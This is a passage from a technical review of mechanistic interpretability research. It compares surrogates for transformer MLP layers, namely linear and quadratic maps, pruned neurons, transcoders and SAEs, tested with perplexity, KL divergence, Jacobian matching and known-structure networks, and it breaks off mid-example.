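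In the other layers, the near-tie suggests that better formulas would help little unless they used more dimensions. It doesn't show that the present formulas describe the MLP well, because even poor predictions of the eight output components would do little harm if those components carry little information that later layers use. An R² for each component would show how well the formulas predict it.

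Formulas could also do better than the PCA-only condition. With seven layers, that condition does worse than skipping them, perhaps because the original MLPs perform poorly on reconstructed inputs unlike those they were trained on. An earlier test supports this explanation. For a fixed number of input components, keeping more output components first lowered perplexity and then raised it. Keeping more of a correct output should rarely hurt, so reducing the input had probably already distorted the output.

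### What has become readable

Tan and colleagues define interpretability in physics as having concise equations in variables "whose physical effects are understood". The Qwen formulas don't meet this standard. A principal component is a weighted sum of all 1,536 dimensions, chosen for its high variance rather than its meaning. If the model stores thousands of features in superposition, 32 perpendicular directions can't separate them. A term such as z₃z₇ would show how two components interact but not what either represents. Researchers could try to interpret a component by finding text that gives it high or low values, as they do with SAE features, but this wasn't tried here.

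The aim was to make the model faster. Replacing seven layers increased the number of tokens processed per second by 18.7%, almost as much as skipping them (19.6%). The researchers say the modified model's trade-off between speed and perplexity is competitive among small open models. Their figures support this for up to four replaced layers. With five, the model has the same perplexity as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (14.21), but Llama is 14% faster.

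### Linear approximations

A linear map, ŷ = Wx + b, is a much simpler formula. Least squares gives the best W and b directly, without a search or dimensionality reduction. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) fitted such maps to single MLP layers in six language models. In GPT-2 Large, replacing any one of the 36 layers raised perplexity by 0.4% to 3.7%. In Pythia-2.8B, the increase was 1.9% for layer 10 but 513% for layer 0. In Qwen's least affected layer, the symbolic formulas raised perplexity by 4.1%. The models differ, so these figures don't show that linear maps are better, but a linear map would be an obvious baseline for the Qwen experiment.

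The errors of linear maps also add up. Replacing the MLP in any one of layers 10 to 13 of GPT-2 Medium with a linear map raised perplexity by at most 2.5%, but replacing all four raised it by 17.9%. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, the model with four linear layers had a lower perplexity than the original, and Balogh argues that the nonlinear MLPs there were "actively harmful". The control weakens this argument, because fine-tuning lowered perplexity by 14.8% in the unmodified model and by only 13.5% in the linear version. Only a version that could mix the linear maps with the original MLPs improved more than the control, by 17.3%.

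Replacing a layer may do little harm to a model's performance because the layer contributes little, so it doesn't prove that the layer is nearly linear. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) measured how well a linear map fits each of the 36 MLP layers in three small models. R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.996, sometimes with large jumps between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, yet R² for layer 1 is 0.95 in GPT-2 and 0.45 in Pythia. A layer's linearity therefore depends on what it learned as well as on its design.

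A high R² did not guarantee that a layer could be replaced safely. In llama-160m, the linear map for layer 0 had an R² of 0.96 but raised perplexity by 76 from a baseline of about 41. In GPT-2's layer 2, the overall R² was 0.996, but the median for individual output dimensions was only 0.16 because most of the variance is in a single direction. Whipp also tested two layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, which is closer to Qwen in size and uses the same kind of gated layer, and found that linear maps explained only 4% to 7% of the variance. Whipp treats this as a rough indication, but it suggests linear maps might fit Qwen's layers poorly too.

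### Quadratic approximations

Adding products of inputs makes the approximation more flexible. Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, derived the best polynomial approximation of an MLP from its weights, assuming that the inputs follow a normal distribution. For the linear part, they use the identity

Cov(φ(u), x) = Cov(u, x) · E[φ′(u)]

where u is a neuron's input before the nonlinearity φ. With ReLU, the last factor is just the probability that the neuron fires.

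Suppose u has mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron ReLU(u) fires half the time, so the best straight line has a slope of 0.5. This line explains 73% of the variance in the activation, and a quadratic explains 97%. The neuron ReLU(u − 2) fires only 2.3% of the time, and a line explains 9% of its variance and a quadratic 35%. Low-degree polynomials therefore poorly approximate neurons that stay off until several conditions hold, like many of those in OthelloGPT.

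Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a small MLP that classifies handwritten digits. The quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs. Because the inputs were pixels, the researchers could display the approximations' main components as images, some of which resembled the digits they detected. They also used the linear approximation to find ten directions in the input images that should affect the network's output. Removing four of them cut the original network's accuracy to below 50%, and removing all ten reduced it to roughly chance, although people could still read the digits. This is good causal evidence that the network used the directions identified with the approximation.

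They left transformers to future work. Whipp added a small set of product terms to the linear maps for the 36 language-model layers, but the median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. A full quadratic might do better, but for one of Qwen's MLP layers it would need about 1.2 million product terms per output.

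## Pruned neurons compared with transcoders

The surrogates above all replace an MLP layer's neurons with something else. A simpler option is to keep the neurons and set all but the most active ones to zero on each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared these pruned neurons with transcoders in models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. With a trained correction, the pruned neurons preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders did, and many of the transcoders' most active features were near-copies of single neurons. Pruned neurons are therefore a baseline that any learned surrogate should have to beat. But the comparison doesn't show that transcoders are unnecessary, mainly because the transcoders apparently did not get the same correction.

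### Two features from each gated neuron

The models in the comparison all use gated layers, where a neuron's activation on input x is

a = φ(g) · u, where g = w_gate · x and u = w_up · x

Here φ is GELU or Swish. When g is large and positive, φ(g) is almost equal to g, so the activation is roughly

g·u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

The activation is about 9 when g = 3 and u = 3, and about −9 when g = 3 and u = −3. A strongly positive activation therefore means that the input points along w_gate + w_up, and a strongly negative one that it points along w_gate − w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two directions the neuron's effective encoders (they write the second as w_up − w_gate). They count each neuron as two features, one that adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream and one that subtracts it. The 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B thus become 20,480 features, compared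 with 262,144 in the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders they tested for that model.

The effective encoders are approximations. An activation of 9 could also come from g = 9 and u = 1, and a small change in u would then have nine times the effect of the same change in g. Still, the average direction for 300 neurons in three layers of Gemma 3 4B roughly matched the prediction.

Pruning keeps the k activations with the largest absolute value in each layer, where k is 32, 64 or 128. With k = 64, more than 99% of the neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B are off on each token. A single activation cutoff for the whole network would not work, because activations in Qwen 3 grow about tenfold from the early layers to the late ones.

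### Correcting the pruned output

Pruning alone works badly. On Gemma 3 4B, the pruned neurons had a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1, which is worse than always predicting the layer's average output. Ameisen and colleagues had also found that neurons did worse than transcoders on both measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore passed the pruned output y through a trained linear map:

ŷ = W_recon y + b

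W_recon starts as the identity matrix, and training adjusts it to reduce both FVU and KL divergence. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders on Gemma 3 4B but a substantially higher FVU. The neurons also had a lower KL divergence in the other models. Adding a skip matrix from the layer's input, and then an adjustment for each neuron, improved FVU but not KL divergence.

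The researchers infer that neurons already contain the structure that matters for the model's predictions, and that some of what transcoders learn reduces reconstruction error without affecting the model's behaviour. This is plausible, since some directions of an MLP layer's output do not affect later layers.

However, the correction W_recon is substantial, with about 6.6 million entries per layer in Gemma 3 4B. Because it is linear, applying it is the same as replacing each neuron's output vector w_i with W_recon w_i. The low KL divergence is therefore stronger evidence for the neurons' activations as units of analysis than for their original output vectors.

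It is also unclear how transcoders compare on FVU with neurons that have a skip matrix. For Gemma 3 4B, the researchers say that the extra terms narrow the gap. In their summary of all the models, transcoders fall between the neurons with and without the skip matrix, so the neurons with it would do better on both measures. But the skip matrix computes an unknown share of the output, as it does in skip transcoders.

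### An uneven comparison

Shabalin and Piotrowski evaluated the transcoders and the neurons on the same text, but they describe a trained correction only for the neurons. This correction was trained on the KL divergence used to score the neurons, while the transcoders were trained only to reconstruct the layer's output.

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that briefly training an existing SAE on KL divergence as well as reconstruction cut the increase in model loss caused by the SAE by 20–50%. A small linear map after the SAE achieved about 60% of this gain, which would be a cut of roughly 12–30%. Combining the methods added little, and Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAE training leaves an error that is easy to correct.

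If transcoders have the same kind of error, part of their higher KL divergence comes from lacking a correction rather than from learning irrelevant structure. A fair comparison would train the same linear map on the transcoders' outputs. Until someone does this, the pruned neurons' advantage is promising but may be overstated.

The KL divergence also depends on the choice of transcoder. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, it was 4.59 for a published Gemma Scope 2 transcoder with about 47 active features and 0.77 for a transcoder with 64 active features that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained themselves.

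Some of their other results avoid the unequal correction. They trained four kinds of transcoder for this layer, each with 32 active features.

| Transcoder | FVU | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.195 | 1.29 |
| Encoder starts from the neurons' directions | 0.209 | 1.16 |
| Each feature can fire only if its assigned neuron is highly active | 0.221 | 1.15 |
| Training pulls each feature towards a mix of four neurons | 0.213 | 1.38 |

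The middle two designs have a higher FVU than the ordinary transcoder but a KL divergence about 10% lower. This supports the claim that better reconstruction doesn't always mean better predictions, though the effect is modest and the last design is worse on both measures.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski define a neuron feature as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder directions are both similar to those of a single neuron. The usual cutoff is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these matches are not due to chance.

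The table shows eight of the 13 public transcoders examined, with a cutoff of 0.7. "Early" and "late" refer to the first and second halves of the network.

| Model | Neuron features as a share of all features, late | Share of activations, early | Share of activations, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 22% | 55% |
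| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7.9% | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.1% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.7% | 43% | 35% |

Across all 13 transcoders, neuron features account for 14% to 59% of activations in the late half of the network, with a median of 51%. By this measure, the paper's summary that they make up over half of late-layer activations is true of seven transcoders. With a cutoff of 0.6, in a single layer two-thirds of the way through each network, the share ranges from 38% to 83%.

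Neuron features are a small part of most transcoders but fire more than ten times as often as other features. This helps reconcile the result with *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, which reports that only 3.2% of the features in a Gemma 2 2B transcoder closely match a neuron and 66% match none. Those percentages are not weighted by how often features fire. The cutoff for a close match was 0.9.

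A neuron feature is usually more selective than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as its neuron fires among the top 32.

To test whether neuron features matter causally, the researchers studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B. Feucht and colleagues had previously linked this ability to 28 neurons in layer 18. Zeroing these neurons cut accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. Removing 87 transcoder features that write in similar directions cut it to 30.6%.

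Of these features, 63 closely matched the neurons, and removing only those lowered accuracy to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so the researchers regard them as artefacts of training. But removing both groups lowered accuracy by 64 points, compared with 19 points for the first group alone. The 24 features seem to matter once the others are gone, much like the backup attention heads in GPT-2 small.

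### Variation between training seeds

If a transcoder finds the layer's real components, retraining it from different random starting weights should find them again. SAEs often fail this test. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared between runs.

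Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the second transcoder had a feature with encoder and decoder similarity above 0.7.

| Total features | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

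In the transcoder with 256,000 features, 89% of neuron features recur, compared with about 3% of the others. Making the transcoder four times as large adds just 1,600 recurring features.

The result is quite different for JumpReLU, the design used in most of the public transcoders the researchers examined. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had about 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 features recur without being copies of neurons. The paper's abstract says that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. If "stably" means that the features recur across seeds, this is true at best for the TopK transcoders. The researchers say they have not worked out what the other recurring features are.

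Limited training may explain much of the instability in the TopK transcoders. Non-neuron features had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 to their random starting directions, while neuron features had moved almost completely away from theirs. Features that stay close to different random starting directions will differ between seeds. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most features that still fired had moved substantially, whether or not they matched a neuron.

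### Matching the layer's Jacobian

A transcoder can give the right output on a token and still respond wrongly when the input changes. For example, x² and 2x both equal 4 at x = 2, but their slopes there are 4 and 2. The Jacobian extends the idea of slope to functions with many inputs and outputs. It is a table of how much each output changes per unit of a tiny change in each input. For an MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B, the table has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, and its values depend on the token.

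A transcoder's Jacobian is simple to calculate. Each active feature contributes the table

d_i e_iᵀ

in which every entry is one number from the feature's decoder vector times one from its encoder vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski added these tables up and measured the cosine similarity between the total and the real layer's Jacobian (the next section describes Jacobian matching in small networks whose computation is known).

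In layer 22, the whole transcoder and its neuron features alone both had a similarity of about 0.3, while the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. In the late layers of six Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders with the same number of active units, and came close to the best possible score for that number.

This is the strongest evidence that neuron features are the part of a transcoder most faithful to the original layer. However, the pruned neurons' advantage is partly built in, because the real Jacobian is a sum of one table per neuron. Pruning keeps some of those tables exactly, while a transcoder has to approximate them. The Jacobian also describes only very small changes. A feature that combines many neurons might have the wrong slope at one point but still predict the effect of a realistic change, such as swapping a word, fairly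 well. The researchers did not test this with interventions.

### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders represent specific phrases much better than neurons do. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", and searched the first six layers for the single neuron and the single transcoder feature that best detected each one. They then checked whether the text that most strongly activated each unit contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for none with neurons.

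Groups of neurons do represent the phrases. A classifier using eight neurons from one layer separated texts containing a given phrase from similar texts without it, with a score of at least 0.98 (chance is 0.5). The information is therefore spread over several neurons, as one would expect from superposition.

The transcoders' advantage over neurons also depends on how the transcoders were trained. In Qwen 3 4B, neurons matched 0.6% of the phrases, and an ordinary TopK transcoder matched 2.6%. Another transcoder, also trained to reconstruct the output from smaller subsets of its features, matched 21.7%.

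Neuron features are also less common in most early layers. In graphs of how the models arrived at particular predictions, they made up at most a third of the features in the first third of the network, but about 40% or more in the last third for nearly every transcoder. A learned surrogate therefore seems most useful in early layers. At 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders also produced more complete graphs than pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders did not.

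Transcoders may be less necessary for mixture-of-experts models because these models have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in the experts matched 20.1% of the phrases. A layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, about half as many as a typical transcoder has features. A transcoder trained on one such layer had close copies of only a quarter of the layer's neurons.

### Scoring neurons on SAE benchmarks

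*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* applied SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), directly to MLP activations. The table gives some of the results for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. The explanation score measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activity from a written description. The probing score measures how accurately a few units can classify text, for example by sentiment.

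| Units | Explanation score | Probing score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.85 | 70% |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 0.85 | 64% |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 100% |
| Top 10 neurons per token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 16% |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 100% |

The scores are close, but untrained neurons with random weights also score close to them, and even beat the top ten trained neurons on probing. These tests have a narrow useful range, so a small difference in score could correspond to a large difference in how well the units describe the model. Keeping only ten neurons makes the neurons almost as easy to explain as SAE features, but loses most of the layer's output.

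One person also examined 50 units of each kind without knowing their source, and found a clear pattern in 27 transcoder features, 15 SAE features, 14 neurons and 18 neurons from the top-ten version. Most of the transcoders' lead came from simple patterns such as particular words. For broader concepts, the counts ranged only from 8 to 11.

### Circuits built from neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether a few neurons can account for a particular behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B. Their prompts were sentence openings such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb, left the top ones unchanged and set the rest to their mean activations.

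Their faithfulness score is the share of the full model's preference that the circuit preserves. For example, if the full model prefers "are" by 4 logits, and setting every neuron to its mean reduces this to 0, a circuit that preserves a preference of 3 logits scores 0.75. They also ablated only the circuit, which should eliminate the preference.

About 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, out of nearly 460,000 in the model. This was about as good as circuits of the same size built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse for two reasons:

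- They used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.
- They estimated each unit's effect with a noisier method. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds the nonlinear steps fixed at their values for the current input and so needs only one backward pass through the network.

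They also traced how the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 important neurons. From these, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On more than half of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

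These interventions are convincing evidence that some individual neurons have specific roles. However, the comparison was with SAEs rather than transcoders, and the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit are harder to interpret. Both tasks also use a narrow range of sentences, so a small circuit doesn't show that its neurons have only one meaning. For example, a neuron that responds to both plural nouns and Korean text would work well as a plural detector in the first task, because none of the sentences are in Korean.

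### Beyond the strongest activations

Neurons are harder to interpret across their whole range of activations than at their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked which unit a new text belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range.

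Another test used 50 neurons from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. For each neuron, a standard clustering method grouped up to 4,096 texts that strongly activated it. A language model could tell which of two clusters a new text came from 93% of the time, so a typical neuron seems to respond to several distinct themes. *NeuronScope* (2026) starts from the same observation and gives a separate explanation for each theme.

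A neuron's meaning can also change with how strongly it activates. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes a neuron whose weaker activations are associated with world news and stronger ones with science and technology.

Transcoders can sometimes separate these meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding text such as "ted". None of them represents only "red", but a TopK transcoder has features that do. The decoder of one of these features had a cosine similarity of 0.73 to a single neuron's output vector and 0.85 to a combination of four. This is only one example, but transcoders are meant to recombine neurons in this way.

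SAE features have a similar weakness. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, note that many are interpretable only when strongly active. They restricted activations to 0 and 1, which made features easier to interpret but increased reconstruction error.

Ignoring weak activations also loses information that transcoders use. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, when a neuron feature is the most active feature on a token, its matching neuron typically ranks about 12th. For the 32nd most active feature, the matching neuron typically ranks about 250th, far below the cutoff for the pruned neurons.

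## Surrogates tested on networks whose computation is known

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with neurons, but nobody knows whether neurons are the right units for describing an ordinary language model. Similarly, we can't tell from the rules of Othello how OthelloGPT applies them. Researchers have therefore also tested surrogates on networks that they built or trained to have known units. Even in these networks, a surrogate with a very small error can compute its outputs differently from the original.

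### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model whose MLP layers already have the form of a transcoder. The model has five layers and a residual stream of width 256, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and computes

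MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where TopK keeps the eight largest activations. The output is therefore

y = Σ a_i v_i

with one term for each of the eight active neurons. Here a_i is the neuron's activation and v_i is its value (its column of V_out). Its key, k_i, is its row of V_in. SAEs and transcoders are supposed to find decompositions like this one, and here researchers can look up the correct answer.

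The sparse model's neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of 100 of them had an average detection score of 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was 61% for an ordinary model that had 1,024 neurons per layer and predicted text about equally well. Making the ordinary model's layers as wide as the sparse model's raised its score only to 67%, so most of the improvement came from sparsity. One neuron in the sparse model fires on statements of a story's moral, such as "learned a lesson".

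Small groups of neurons can account for particular predictions. The model gives "eat" a probability of 98% after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". It keeps about 95% of that probability when all but 11 MLP neurons are set to zero.

### How well surrogates recover the true vectors

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer's output and a transcoder to imitate the whole layer. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, as did the layer itself.

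To compare the learned vectors with the true ones, the researchers used the mean maximum cosine similarity:

MMCS = (1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(u_i, r_j)

The score is the average similarity between each of the N true vectors u_i and the learned vector r_j most similar to it. If the true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the learned ones are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the best matches have similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the score is 0.9.

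The transcoder had a normalised squared error of 0.01, compared with 0.038 for the SAE. Its decoder vectors had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true values, compared with 0.465 for the SAE's. The ranking was the same when the researchers changed the number of active features or used two other sparsity methods, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK chooses the largest activations across a batch of tokens, so the number per token can vary, and Matryoshka trains smaller sets of features inside larger ones. The table gives averages over three training runs for each setting.

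| Sparsity method | Error, transcoder | Error, SAE | Match to true values, transcoder | Match to true values, SAE | Match to true keys, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.709 | 0.464 | 0.564 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.661 | 0.378 | 0.493 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.720 | 0.469 | 0.593 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.701 | 0.411 | 0.564 |
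| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.559 | 0.365 | 0.422 |

The transcoder clearly outscored the SAE, but its absolute scores were modest. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.709 are about 45° apart, and the keys match even less well, at 0.564. The transcoder had the right width, number of active features and nonlinearity to copy the layer exactly, yet it reached an error of 1% with a noticeably different set of vectors.

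The average score makes it hard to tell how much the learned vectors differ from the true ones. Random vectors would still score about 0.24, because each true vector is matched to the closest of 8,192 candidates. An average of 0.71 could mean that every match is mediocre, or that 62% of the neurons have a perfect match and the rest match no better than chance. Any poor matches may well be for rare neurons, since these contribute little to the error. The score also matches keys and values separately, so it doesn't show whether the feature with the right key also has the right value.

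### Why the transcoder did better

The result surprised Korznikov and colleagues because they consider the transcoder's task harder. A transcoder must learn both when each neuron fires and what it writes. They suggest that an SAE can reach a low error with merely convenient features, but that a transcoder is less able to do so because it must imitate the layer's whole function.

An earlier paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026), tested four kinds of SAE on data generated from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. When some directions were much more common than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%, and it recovered 99.9% when all directions were equally common. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee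 that the features are right. The SAE in the main comparison on the sparse model also used TopK, the design that recovered the most directions in these tests, so a weak SAE design can't explain its poor match.

Another possible explanation is that the SAE's task is harder than it looks. The researchers point out that the true values are available to the SAE as decoder vectors. But its encoder must also work out from the sum y which eight neurons were active, using one weighted sum per feature. Suppose the values are random vectors of length 1, and seven neurons have an activation of 1 and the eighth has 0.5. Measuring how far y points along each value gives about 0.5 for the weaker neuron, but several of the 8,184 inactive neurons would have higher readings by chance. The transcoder avoids this problem because it can read the layer's input with the same keys as the layer.

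The runs with different sparsity settings partly address this objection, since a transcoder with four active features can't copy a layer with eight. But the transcoder's form is still very similar to the layer's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that researchers need a fairly clear idea of the form of a network's computation before they can choose a faithful replacement architecture. Korznikov and colleagues knew the form because they had designed the network. For the gated layers of current language models, the choice of a transcoder's form is at best a guess.

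### From sparse networks to ordinary ones

Tests on the sparse model can show that a training method fails even when a correct sparse answer exists, but they don't establish that ordinary layers have such an answer. Only 0.1% of the sparse model's neurons are active on a token, compared with 10–50% in the ordinary model that Geva and colleagues studied. The sparse model is also tiny, and its neurons mostly track phrasing, characters' states and the conventions of children's stories. The comparison of surrogates used one layer of one model.

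In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer. The MLP's normalised error was 0.078. They then measured which sparse neurons tended to be active at the same time as each new neuron. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical new neuron's associations. One new neuron combined unrelated roles, as the theory of superposition predicts. It had four, including predicting body parts after "own" and time expressions after "upon".

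The new neurons' weights also resembled a mixture of the sparse neurons' weights. For each new neuron, the researchers averaged the sparse neurons' vectors, weighting each by its association with the new neuron. This average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 to the new neuron's own vector. Shuffling the associations reduced the similarity to 0.15.

A next step would be to train transcoders on this compressed layer and check whether they recover the 8,192 original neurons. This would better indicate how well surrogates work on ordinary language models, because the transcoders would have to undo superposition. The answer would be less certain than for the sparse layer, since the compressed layer is only an approximation and may not use all the original features.

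Findings from sparse networks sometimes carry over to ordinary ones. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Simple tasks needed circuits about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, one model averaged a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that a longer list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. Longer lists did cause mistakes, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability.

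A sparse model could also act as a surrogate for the whole of an existing ordinary model, using trained maps between their activations at each layer. Early attempts at this have given only preliminary results, and sparse models are very inefficient to train.

### A transcoder that memorises its data

The sparse language model shows that a transcoder's vectors can differ from the true ones, but not what the transcoder does instead. Olah studied this in a much simpler case, where the original network takes the absolute value of each input number. Two ReLU neurons per number do this exactly:

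y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_i is 0.4, the first neuron outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0. If x_i is −0.4, the outputs are swapped. In the training data, each x_i has a fixed probability of being a random number between −1 and 1, and is otherwise 0. A transcoder trained on this data learned the original neurons almost exactly.

Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical. The repeated point was

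p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …)

The original network has no special treatment for p. It handles the first three numbers separately, with one active neuron for each. The transcoder, however, learned an additional feature that contributes

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

where λ and b are constants. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the feature's activation at p is 3 − 2 = 1, so it outputs p, which is the correct answer. If only two of the three numbers are 1 and the third is 0, its activation is 0.

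The sparsity penalty favors this because it is lower with one active feature at p than with three. But the ordinary features for x₁, x₂ and x₃ must now stay off at p, or the output would be too large. Olah found that their directions had rotated to keep them off. A feature with a positive weight on x₁ and no constant term can be off at p only if it also has a negative weight on x₂ or x₃. Its activation then depends on inputs that should have no effect on |x₁|.

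The transcoder is accurate at p but computes its output differently from the original network. Suppose the first number falls from 1 to 0.9. The original network then outputs (0.9, 1, 1, 0, …). If only the memorising feature is active, with the constants above, its activation falls to 0.9 and the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0, …). The first number therefore influences the first three outputs in the transcoder, but only the first output in the original network.

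To see when this happens, Olah measured how much each feature f memorises:

m(f, p) = ReLU(y_f(p)·p̂ − max_j y_f(p)·e_j)

Here y_f(p) is the feature's contribution to the output at p, p̂ is p scaled to length 1, and e_j is the direction of one of the first three numbers. A feature that outputs (1, 1, 1) scores √3 − 1, or about 0.73. One that outputs (1, 0, 0) scores 0, because its output aligns more closely with the direction of a single number than with p. The total over all features depended on the product of how often p was repeated and how strong the sparsity penalty was.

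Real text contains many repeated passages, such as software licences and standard legal phrases. Language models memorise some of these, and a faithful transcoder should have features for the ones they memorise. A memorising feature could therefore come from either the original model or the transcoder's own training, and researchers would have to intervene on the original model to find out which. Removing duplicates from the transcoder's training data might help, though Olah didn't test this.

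### Matching Jacobians during training

The Jacobian, which the previous section used to compare transcoders with neurons, exposes the mistake. For the first three numbers at p, and with the constants above, the two tables of slopes are:

| Output | Original: effect of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Memorising feature: effect of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

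Olah proposes adding the difference between the Jacobians to the transcoder's training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, which is 6 in the example. Comparing the weights directly would be less useful, because a layer can compute the same function with its neurons in a different order, or with larger input weights and smaller output weights. Neither change affects the Jacobian.

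Calculating the full table for every token would be far too expensive in a large model. Olah therefore uses a random vector v and penalises

c‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖²

where c is a constant that depends on the scale of v. On average, this equals the full penalty. In the example, v could be a list of three numbers, each randomly chosen to be 1 or −1, with c = 1. When all three have the same sign, the penalty is 12. When one differs, it is 4. The second case is three times as common, so the average is (12 + 3 × 4)/4 = 6, as it should be.

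Training with this penalty removed the memorising feature and brought the transcoder closer to the original, but the features for the first three numbers were still slightly rotated.

The remedy has risks. A transcoder could learn features with large weights that are barely active, which would adjust its slopes with little loss of sparsity. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable in a network with superposition. If one feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian reflects everything else those neurons help to represent, and a transcoder that reproduced all of this would be less simple.

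Olah asks readers to treat the results as preliminary and to have low confidence in the claims. Low confidence seems right for the remedy, which has worked in one very small example. The memorisation example is more secure because it only has to show that such a failure can happen.

### Hand-built and compiled networks

The small logical network in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step and still be right on every possible input. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two facts is true. Each fact is coded as 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

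e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

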